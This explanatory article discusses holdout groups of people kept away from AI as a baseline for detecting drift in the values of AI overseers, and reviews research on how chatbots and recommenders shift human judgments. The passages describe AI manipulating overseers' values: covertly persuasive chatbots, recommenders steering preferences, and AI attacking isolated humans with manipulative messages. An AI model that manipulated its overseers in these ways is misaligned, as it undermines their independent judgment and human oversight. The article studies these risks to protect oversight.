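# Unexposed holdout groups as a baseline for detecting value drift in AI overseers

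## What is an unexposed holdout of overseers, and what is it meant to detect?

An unexposed holdout of overseers is a group of people who could judge the behaviour of AI systems, but whom researchers deliberately keep away from AI so that their values can serve as a baseline for those of the people who actually supervise it. Developers train, test and approve their systems partly by asking humans what is good, bad or acceptable. Those humans also use AI, read what it writes and live among others who do, so their values could shift under its influence. The shift could go unnoticed, because the usual check on one human judgment is another human judgment, and the other humans are under the same influence. Researchers would look for such a shift by comparing the supervisors' values with the holdout's.

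### What overseers do

An overseer is a person whose judgments are used to train, evaluate or approve an AI system. Much of the training work is piecework by freelancers, who write ideal answers to questions a chatbot might receive, draw up criteria for a good answer, and grade real conversations. Mercor, which recruits such people for AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature.

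Other overseers monitor systems that are already in service. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report and a hospital compliance officer who orders the retraining of a model. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Some of an overseer's decisions are factual, such as whether the software missed a haemorrhage. A holdout is meant for the moral ones, such as the judgments about justice and fairness that Gaube and colleagues count among an overseer's tasks.

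### Why overseers are in constant contact with AI

AI systems now produce more work than people can check unaided, and some of it is too difficult for them to check at all. In amplified oversight, AI tools help humans judge such work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a human cannot approve every step an AI agent takes, and recommends approval at set checkpoints, monitoring, and AI-assisted review.

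In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The best arrangement, which reached 91.3%, used the AI's verdict where it was confident and sent the remaining sentences to humans, who saw the evidence the AI had found but not its conclusions. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on it too heavily. These results give developers a good reason to provide overseers with AI assistance, and they seem unlikely to stop doing so.

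Raters who have AI help can be less accurate when the AI is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 safety-related questions. Where Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong, committees of three unaided raters were right on 36.7% of questions, compared with 20.6% for committees whose members had first seen candidate answers from Sonnet. The researchers treat this as an observed difference between conditions, not a proven effect of the assistance. A rater who defers to a suggested answer has not necessarily changed their values, and may judge just as before once the assistant is gone. But the result does suggest that judgments made alongside an AI are less independent of it than they appear.

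Some contact is also unofficial. OpenAI pays human "AI trainers" to rate its systems' output, and some of them used AI to do the rating, according to a 404 Media report relayed in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026).

### Why a system would inherit its overseers' drift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers collect people's preferences between answers, fit a model that predicts those preferences, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. The procedure does not distinguish a preference that a rater has held since childhood from one they picked up from a chatbot last month.

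There is direct evidence that raters' values pass into the system. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. The models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness.

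A model may even exaggerate its judges' views. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and trained models on them using five sequences of methods. They counted how often each model sided with each group. A model amplified the imbalance if, for example, 70% of its training answers came from one group and it sided with that group more than 70% of the time. All five sequences produced amplification on the questions that the training covered. Models also leaned in the same direction, though less strongly, on questions it did not cover. When the models reasoned before answering, their lean stayed close to the proportions in the data.

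Both teams compared groups that differed from the start, rather than following judges whose views changed over time. But training uses only the judgments, not their history, so the views of a new majority of overseers would probably pass into a model as readily as those of an old one. The resulting lean may also be hard to remove. Liu and colleagues found that further training on a balanced set erased an existing lean when it used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, but left most of it in place when it used direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

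The influence can then feed back into the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and learn the reinforced beliefs in the next round of training. They argue that developers wrongly treat preference data as independent of the model. In their mathematical model, an AI system gives weight λ₁ to the opinion of each of N − 1 users, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's opinion. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, everyone settles on a false belief. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. The mathematical model concerns questions with a true answer and leaves out the forces that pull people back towards it, such as fact-checking, so it is better read as an account of how a loop could work than as a forecast.

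### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a lasting change in what a person judges good, bad or acceptable. The definition is neutral and covers moral learning as well as corruption. According to Gallup (2026), support among US adults for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and has since fallen to 65%. Both the rise and the fall count as drift, though many people would call the rise progress and the fall a lapse, and others would say the reverse.

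The same goes for an overseer who talks with an AI system every day. They may meet a sound argument they had never considered, or an unsound but very persuasive one, and either could change their view. The word "lasting" rules out moods, careless answers and momentary deference to an assistant.

### Why overseers' own past is not enough

Asking overseers the same questions every year can show that their answers have changed, but not whether AI caused the change, because other people's views change too. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers 20 behaviours that the pollster asks Americans about each year. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who find a behaviour morally acceptable fell by six to nine points for five of the 20, including gambling and birth control. An overseer whose views moved with the country's would show drift even if they had never used a chatbot.

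Opinions about AI are no steadier. Gallup (2026), in its survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed. A company that compared its overseers' views only with their own earlier views could easily mistake a partisan shift for the influence of its product.

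Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, show how such a comparison can mislead. They asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas from 0 to 10, adjusted their system to fit the ratings, and had the same people rate a second batch, typically about three weeks later. The second batch received higher raw ratings. But each researcher had also rated one human-written idea both times, and the score of that unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 points. When the team subtracted this rise, the apparent improvement disappeared. With so few raters, though, a rise of that size could be chance (P = 0.12). Repeating an unchanged item can show that raters' standards have shifted, but finding out why also requires a comparison with people who were not exposed to the suspected cause.

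Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is how the same overseers' values would have changed over the same period without AI. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, faced the same difficulty with the software that chooses what people see in an online feed. They estimated the natural shift, meaning the change that would have occurred without the system, and looked at departures from it. They also considered using users' initial preferences as the baseline, but called this "very crude" because people's preferences change anyway. To approximate the natural shift, they simulated users who saw a random selection of items. A large departure was a reason to investigate further, not proof of harm in itself. A holdout of overseers would apply the same idea to real people, using the unexposed group's change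 to estimate the natural shift.

### Three kinds of unexposed

Exposure means contact with AI output. The contact can be direct, by using a system, or second-hand, through people, media or institutions that use one. "Unexposed" can therefore describe quite different people, depending on which kinds of contact count.

A never-user is someone who has never operated an AI system. In the Rutgers survey, 28% of US adults had not used any major AI tool, down from 50% in November 2024. Comparing overseers with never-users estimates the total effect of the overseers' direct AI use, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike.

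An abstainer does not use AI now but may have used it for years. A company could create abstainers by asking some of its staff to stop, though many workers would have to change jobs to do so, because 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their work requires AI. Abstainers are a baseline only for the effect of continued use. If most of the change in people's values happens in their first months with a chatbot and then lasts, abstainers will have changed too, and comparing them with current users won't reveal it.

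A shielded person is also protected from second-hand influence. They do not read articles that a chatbot drafted, get feedback that their manager generated with AI, or hear from friends what an AI advised. This standard is much stricter than not using AI, and few of the 28% are likely to meet it. It matters because AI may change the values of a whole society. If a never-user's newspaper, colleagues and family all rely on AI, the never-user's values may shift along with theirs. Only a comparison with a shielded group could distinguish that shift from ordinary social change.

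These categories overlap. For example, a person may be well shielded from AI today but have used it heavily last year. Anyone who proposes a holdout has to say which kind they mean, because the choice determines what a gap between the groups would measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a company asks its overseers to rate how acceptable a practice is, from 0 (wholly unacceptable) to 100 (wholly acceptable). The ratings in this example are invented, but researchers do collect ratings of this sort. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) had 587 Americans judge 100 uses of AI, and their collective verdicts ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. The company also asks a holdout group the same question, and asks both groups again some years later.

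| | First rating | Later rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed overseers | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Holdout | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The exposed overseers have drifted by 8 points compared with their own past. The holdout suggests that 3 of those points would have happened anyway, so the company attributes the other 5 to exposure. Statisticians call this subtraction a difference-in-differences.

The method can also find an effect when the exposed overseers' own answers don't change. Suppose society had turned against the practice, and the holdout had fallen from 50 to 45 while the exposed overseers stayed at 50. The estimated effect of exposure would again be 5 points, this time because AI had kept the overseers from changing along with everyone else.

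To attribute the 5 points to AI, the company has to make three assumptions. First, the groups must be comparable, meaning that without AI both would have changed by the same amount. They can start from different scores, but if the holdout consists of people who dislike new technology, for example, their values may have been changing differently anyway. Second, there must be no spillover, meaning that AI doesn't influence the holdout through exposed people or their products. If it does, part of the holdout's 3-point rise is also due to AI, and the estimate of 5 is too low. Third, both groups must understand the question in the same way on both occasions. If the question is about confiding in a chatbot, someone who does so every evening and someone who has never seen one may give different numbers because they picture different things, even if they hold the same values.

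## Who has proposed isolating human judges from AI?

AI safety researchers have discussed keeping some people away from AI to protect their judgment since at least 2012, when the idea began to appear online. Most of those who raised it wanted the isolated people to decide what AI systems should do, because AI would not have influenced their values. Members of a holdout group decide nothing, and researchers compare them with the exposed overseers to measure value drift. The nearest precedent for using isolation this way comes from research on recommender systems. No one appears to have published a protocol for a standing holdout of AI overseers.

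### A person reflecting in a simulation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a way to give a powerful AI a goal without writing down what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "indirect normativity" for this approach, which defines good outcomes through a process that would work out what they are. As far as Christiano knew, his was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

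The process he chose was the deliberation of a simulated person. Developers would use brain scans to define a simulation of a particular human and place it in an environment with unlimited computing power. After deliberating, the simulated person would give the AI a score, which the AI would aim to maximize. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 online discussion in which Christiano answered questions about the scheme, participants explained that it might not need an impossibly large computer, because the AI could reason about the simulation's likely result without running it.

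The simulated person needs isolation because the AI has a stake in the answer. One participant worried that the AI would make the person choose a standard that was easy to meet, and another replied that the simulation should take no input at all. An older proposal, the "AI box", would confine a dangerous AI so that it could not influence people, whereas this one confines the person. Christiano would still let the person choose to simulate the AI and watch it reason, so the isolation would last only as long as the person wanted it to.

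Several critics thought isolation would itself change the person. One imagined being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, and suggested that such a prisoner might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by building an extremely pleasant environment and a community to work with. But he conceded that values could change in other ways. For example, a person given infinitely powerful computers would realise their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

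Other critics objected to the person's freedom to choose their environment, because early choices would shape later ones. Someone who began by creating an attractive companion might end up pursuing pleasure and never answer the question. The person would also have to prevent value drift in themselves and everyone they created, which one critic considered far too hard.

A real holdout would face a milder version of these problems. People who give up AI for ten years for a study will know they are unusual. They may come to resent their situation or take pride in it, and either attitude could affect their answers.

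### A century in a secured box

Several years later Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, described a simpler scenario to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had often criticised Christiano's proposals. An AI would put a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, then acquire as much power as it could while keeping the box intact. After 100 years it would ask the people inside what to do next. They could settle some questions and leave the rest for another century. Taylor used the scenario to ask whether developers could build a safe AI without first solving deep philosophical problems. She did not present it as a good plan, since only the people in the box would survive. Christiano joined the discussion and defended the scenario against Dai's objections.

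Dai and Christiano disagreed about whether the box could be kept secure. Dai expected other AIs to attack it, for example by sending a manipulative message to the people inside, and a single success would be enough. Christiano answered that guarding the box should be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could simply relay no messages. Dai was not persuaded, because an AI can copy itself, compare the copies and move to safer machines, and a box of humans can do none of this. An attacker might also find a loophole in the definition of "secure" that the developers had given the AI.

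They also disagreed about how able the people inside would need to be. Dai thought the 10,000 smartest, sanest and most philosophically competent people on Earth might give a reasonable answer after a century. Christiano thought that a single person with one day to think would be good enough, and that a group of ten with ten days would be an improvement. In his view, they would only need to make some progress towards becoming wiser while preserving their values, and could then continue from a better position. Dai thought the group would eventually have to solve every important philosophical problem, and would have to refrain from using its enormous power until it knew how to do so safely. He asked how many would vote to go back in the box if the answer was not ready after 100 years. Christiano replied that the box could grow into something like a city and then a country, and that many people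 would be happy to stay.

This was part of a broader disagreement, which Dai called "metaphilosophical paternalism", about how much outside support, or how benign an environment, people need before they can be expected to work out what they really value. Dai noted that Christiano's 2012 proposal sheltered the person, while later ones had people living in hostile surroundings and reading potentially manipulative messages under time pressure. Christiano thought deliberation was about as risky inside the box as outside it. Dai was more pessimistic about both settings, arguing that people's thinking tends to diverge when they cannot easily check their ideas with experiments or proofs, as in politics and religion.

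If Dai is right about divergence, a single holdout is a weak baseline. Its values could drift in a direction peculiar to that group, and researchers would mistake this for the natural shift. Several holdouts that had no contact with one another would show how far unexposed groups drift apart.

### Cutting off all contact

In 2018 Dai described in more detail what people might need protection from. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and attackers can design inputs, known as adversarial examples, that make them fail. Dai saw no reason to think human values were immune to similar problems. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could change people's circumstances faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or produce a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

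People could also use AI to change one another's values on purpose. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because it is easy to check whether a target has adopted the intended view and much harder to teach an AI how manipulation differs from useful discussion.

Dai considered a defence that would cut a person off from all outside contact, including contact with other humans, because any of them might be passing on what someone else's AI had composed. Dai rejected this as a solution because it would badly harm the isolated person's moral development. Christiano has made the related point that people rely on conversation to reconcile conflicting desires, to hear arguments they would not have thought of, and to stay sane.

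This harm would also introduce error into a holdout comparison. If isolation stunts moral development, the exposed overseers will diverge from the holdout even if AI has no effect on them. Researchers would then attribute to AI a difference caused by isolation.

One AI safety researcher disputed Dai's analogy, replying that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond them, so their considered judgments may be reliable even when their snap judgments are not. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. But cults and conspiracy theories show that humans can already get past this safeguard in other humans, and Dai expected it to be less effective against AI.

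### Early commitments not to use AI advisers

The subject came up again after the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* in December 2021. The report concerns how to get an AI to disclose information it has but does not show. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras will record, then choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, and the model may contain information about the tampering that never appears in the footage. ARC wanted a way to train the model to report this information.

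Part of the report extends this work to influences on people's values. It describes a chain of delegation in which a person in 2028 judges whether 2029 is going well, a person in 2029 judges 2030, and so on. Something may change people's values along the way without their noticing. For example, someone who does not understand how advertisements affect them has no strong preference about which ones to watch, and would be equally willing to delegate to future selves who had watched different ones.

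Dai at first read this part of the report as a way to block manipulation and let helpful arguments through. Christiano explained that it was less ambitious and would filter out influences that significantly change a person's values and that the person does not specifically want. It would not help someone who could not tell whether a friend was being helpful or manipulative. Such a person could reflect separately from others until wise enough to judge who was safe, or talk only to people they trusted. They could also commit early to not using powerful AI advisers, though Christiano warned that the time for such commitments was quickly passing.

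An early commitment is closer to a practical holdout than a simulation or a sealed box is. Ordinary people could make one, and it works best if they do so before they are exposed to AI. Christiano's warning has held up well, since the share of people who have never used AI has fallen rapidly. He had also moved away from the simulated person of 2012, partly because people in such a strange situation might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from people in the real world. He now preferred to rely on people living in the real world with an AI to defend them.

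Such an AI would isolate people selectively. In another exchange, Christiano described a future in which automated systems inspect most messages and tell the recipient what effect each one is meant to have. Dai considered how this could be done, suggesting that a filter might predict what each sender would naturally say and treat anything unexpected as a sign that an AI had manipulated them. But then anyone who had honestly changed their mind would look compromised, and moral progress would depend on what the filters expected. Christiano replied that he would judge the likely effect of a message, not the state of its sender, and that recognising manipulation should take about as much sophistication as producing it. People who live behind either kind of filter are in constant contact with AI, so they could not serve as an unexposed group.

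A later online proposal, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, also treats isolation as protection. "Fooming" is slang for rapid self-improvement by AI, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The proposal is that anyone who lets AI systems improve themselves or create their successors should still let people choose a world without such systems.

### Estimating the natural shift without isolating anyone

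The idea of a natural shift comes from Carroll and colleagues' work on recommender systems. They proposed a way to estimate the shift from records of people who had used a recommender.

They start with a log of the items each user saw and the ones they picked. The log does not record preferences, so the team trains a neural network to infer them. Given a user's history, the network produces a probability distribution over that user's preferences at the next step. The team then predicts the next pick from these inferred preferences by assuming that people are more likely to pick items they value more. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the real picks.

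The trained network can then stand in for the user. The team gives it a list of items from an undeployed recommender, draws a simulated pick, adds the pick to the user's history, and repeats. Many runs show how preferences would probably develop under that recommender. To estimate the natural shift, the team uses a recommender that selects items at random. The ideal baseline would be people who could see and weigh all the available content, but no such people exist. Random selection at least removes the recommender's control over what people see.

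The next step is to decide how much departure from the natural shift is worrying. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good and bad changes. They list some changes they are prepared to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat the area around them as a trust region. The natural shift is their main candidate. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step under the recommender, and sₜ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. E is the average over possible outcomes, and Σ adds up the steps. The distance is large when users like what they pick but would have cared little for it if their preferences had developed naturally.

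Finally, the team penalizes departures by changing the recommender's training objective. Ordinary training counts only how much users value the picks at the time. The new objective also counts how much users would value the same picks under their initial preferences and under their natural preferences. A recommender that increases engagement by changing users' preferences scores lower on the two added terms.

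The team tested the method on simulated users because nobody could check the inferred preferences of real people against their true ones. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and started the users near 130 degrees. They also made users more predictable in certain other regions, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving users there. Some recommenders maximised immediate engagement, while others used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. The table gives the total value of users' picks, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

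| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the highest engagement by driving users' preferences into one small region. The users would on balance have disliked what they picked if they had judged it by their natural preferences. The penalty cut this recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences.

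The preferences of users who saw random items also drifted, but in the opposite direction from those of users with an unpenalized recommender. Comparing the recommender's users only with their own starting preferences would therefore have understated its effect.

The table's figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which makes the estimates look more reliable than they were. When the team used the network's inferred preferences, the long-term recommender without a penalty scored 8.91 instead of 6.33. The penalized version still scored much higher, but the network's estimates left out part of the harm. The team also designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, so the results are weak evidence of how often real recommenders manipulate people.

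The method would be hard to apply to overseers. Shuffling the items in a feed gives a fairly neutral baseline. A chatbot has no equivalent, because random sentences would be useless and any coherent answer could influence the reader. To estimate the natural shift in overseers' values, researchers need people who are not using AI, or some substitute for them.

### Deciding or being compared

In the earlier worked example, the holdout's rating ended at 53 and the exposed overseers' at 58. A company that keeps a holdout for measurement would record the 5-point gap and look into its cause, while one that keeps it for protection would adopt 53 as its standard. Adopting 53 assumes that the holdout's judgment is better, which the comparison cannot show because the exposed overseers may have learned something.

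Protection and measurement also require different people. If the isolated group is to decide humanity's future, it makes sense to choose the wisest people available, as Dai suggested. A holdout used for measurement should instead resemble the overseers, including in their faults, because 10,000 exceptional philosophers would probably have changed differently from ordinary overseers even without AI.

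The effects of a breach also depend on whether the isolated group has power. Attackers have a reason to manipulate a group that holds great power, and a single message could ruin it. A holdout that decides nothing is a less attractive target, and a small leak would usually just make the estimated effect of AI somewhat too small. This advantage shrinks if decisions depend on the comparison. If a regulator restricted any company whose overseers' values had drifted too far from the holdout's, the company would benefit if the holdout's values drifted in the same direction.

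Carroll and colleagues used the natural shift first to measure a recommender's influence and then to limit that influence with a penalty, which they acknowledged would also discourage some harmless changes. A company that trained its AI to keep overseers' values close to those of a holdout group would face the same tradeoff, and might suppress moral learning along with corruption.

Two recent studies of drift use fixed items as a baseline rather than unexposed people. *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with automated evaluation, where scores may change because either the AI system or the judge has changed. It proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that humans labelled before monitoring began. The judge rescores these items periodically, and since neither the items nor the labels change, any movement in the scores must come from the judge. The unchanged research idea that Zhang and colleagues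 gave their raters twice served the same purpose.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to join a baseline group that read a fixed response to the same dilemma. They then measured everyone's value priorities. Because the researchers had synthesized the fixed response from the three chatbots' output, the experiment can isolate the effect of conversing with an AI, but not the effect of contact with one.

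## Does contact with AI change people's moral judgments?

Contact with AI changes people's moral judgments in the short run when someone has set up the AI to change them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight questionable acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating an act, each participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again.

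For four of the acts, participants discussed the act itself with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to shift their rating without admitting it. If the participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person involved. If it was below 5, the chatbot stressed harms and duties. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot could argue in either direction. For the other four acts, which served as the control condition, participants chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

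| Average immorality rating | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for stricter ratings | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for more lenient ratings | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The top row covers only 26 people because the others had given no low ratings for the chatbot to raise. Ratings rose by 1.25 points when the chatbot pushed for strictness and fell by 0.50 when it pushed for leniency. Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew over the following two weeks, but the control ratings suggest that the leniency effect did not. The persuaded ratings fell by a further 0.17 points, but the control ratings fell by the same amount, so a difference-in-differences gives an effect of 0.47 points on both occasions.

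The chatbot had much less influence on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Their answers shifted modestly just after the conversations, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. When the team analysed the two directions separately, the only significant change was that people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted harsher punishment at the follow-up. Someone may come to see an act as less wrong and still want the same penalty. Overseers often have to decide what to do about a system's behaviour, so a change in their moral ratings may not change their decisions to the same degree.

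The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes, because participants in the control condition never discussed the act. Thinking about it for that long might moderate an extreme rating by itself.

### Regression to the mean

A more serious reason to doubt the two-week result is regression to the mean. Ratings are partly chance, so a person who gives an act an 8 or a 2 on a whim will probably rate it closer to the middle next time. Teng's chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would tend to go anyway. The problem doesn't show in the average control rating, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

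Teng and colleagues replied to this objection by splitting the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it, then comparing each group with the persuaded acts that started on the same side. Just after the conversations, only the persuaded ratings had changed, and the difference from the controls was significant in both directions (P = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. But people who rate the same act twice within minutes may remember their first answer, which would keep the control ratings unchanged and hide any regression to the mean.

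The reply is less convincing for the follow-up ratings. Between the second and third ratings, the control acts that had started high fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the persuaded ratings stayed about the same. The team concluded that the persuasion had lasted. But if only the control ratings fell, the gap between the two narrowed, so some of the drop that the chatbot produced in five minutes would have happened within two weeks without it. The estimate of 0.47 points is therefore probably too high for the effect at follow-up. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in persuaded and control acts with similar starting scores, but the team does not report one.

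### Choosing the direction at random

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the direction in which the AI pushes each person. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong because they break moral rules, even if they do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

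In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so utilitarianism accepts the act and deontology rejects it. In the other ten, the benefit is too small and both theories reject the act. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets produces separate scores for how strongly they lean towards each theory.

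The two groups started with similar scores. After the discussions, people who had talked with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than the other group, and people who had talked with the utilitarian one scored 0.98 higher on utilitarianism. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain these gaps, because it should affect two randomly assigned groups equally. About a fifth of the 160 recruits had dropped out by the two-week follow-up, which could have distorted the result somewhat.

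Everyone in this experiment talked with an AI, so it shows that the chatbots had different effects but not how much each one changed people's judgments. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who answered the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, users of the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. Users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism, and their deontology scores did not differ significantly. This experiment had no follow-up.

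Both research teams retested people on the same cases they had discussed, so a participant might have remembered concluding that the manager's favouritism wasn't so bad without having changed any general view about fairness. The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues came closer to testing new cases, because participants also gave their opinions of 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The shift towards utilitarianism did not carry over to any of them. The shift towards deontology was associated with more opposition to almost all of them, but this finding comes from a mediation analysis, which combines the chatbot's effect on people's moral leanings with the relationship between those leanings and their policy views. Only the chatbot was randomly assigned, so the relationship between leanings and policy views could have other causes.

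### Verdicts and reasons

People seem less influenced by an AI's moral verdict when it comes without reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people faced a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. They randomly assigned 165 people to four groups, all of whom answered 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six supposed participants, who worked for the researchers and gave identical answers. The remaining two groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI. One heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification. The AI was a person playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the human majority or the supposed AI gave answers that most people would reject.

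The researchers scored conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only verdicts. The two AI conditions differed by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. The difference between the human majority and the reasoning AI was not significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the two could still differ in influence. Venerina and colleagues also describe the index as the distance from the control group's answers. By that definition, a low score should mean that people resisted the pressure, so the ranking is less certain than it appears from the statistics.

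Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human-majority group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons. The team infers that people went along with the human majority without being convinced, but were persuaded by the AI. That is plausible, though the experiment ended the same day and so cannot show whether the persuasion lasted.

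AI often fails to change people's moral judgments even when it gives reasons. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gave people AI-written arguments against their own verdicts on two versions of the trolley problem. Participants judged whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. About 32% reversed their verdict in the first case and 37% in the second. The researchers had expected more reversals in the first case, but the difference was not significant.

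Overseers who use AI assistance are likely to see reasons as well as verdicts, because critiques and explanations are what make it useful for checking difficult work. The more influential condition in Venerina's experiment therefore better resembles their job.

### When framing has little effect

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views on defence spending, a political question that involves values. Each of the 514 American participants discussed the topic with one of three chatbots. One framed the facts to favour cuts, one framed them to favour increases, and one was neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase) before and after the conversation.

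The average rating fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts and rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured increases. It also fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot. Relative to the neutral group, the chatbot that favoured cuts lowered ratings by only 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant, while the one that favoured increases raised them by 0.43, which was. A company that looked only at before-and-after ratings would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot favouring cuts was more persuasive. Neither chatbot significantly affected preferences on the five other spending topics in the study.

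These results cover only 336 of the 514 recruits. The other 178 left because of connection errors, had too few exchanges with the chatbot, or did not finish the survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's slant were more likely to give up, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which a chatbot that clashes with someone's values pushes them further the other way, but their evidence for it is thin. Among conservatives, 12 of the 35 who talked with the chatbot favouring cuts moved towards more spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one. Just over half of the liberals who talked with the chatbot favouring increases did not change their preference. The researchers count this as resistance, but almost three quarters of the liberals who talked with the neutral one did not change theirs either.

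### Influence without an argument

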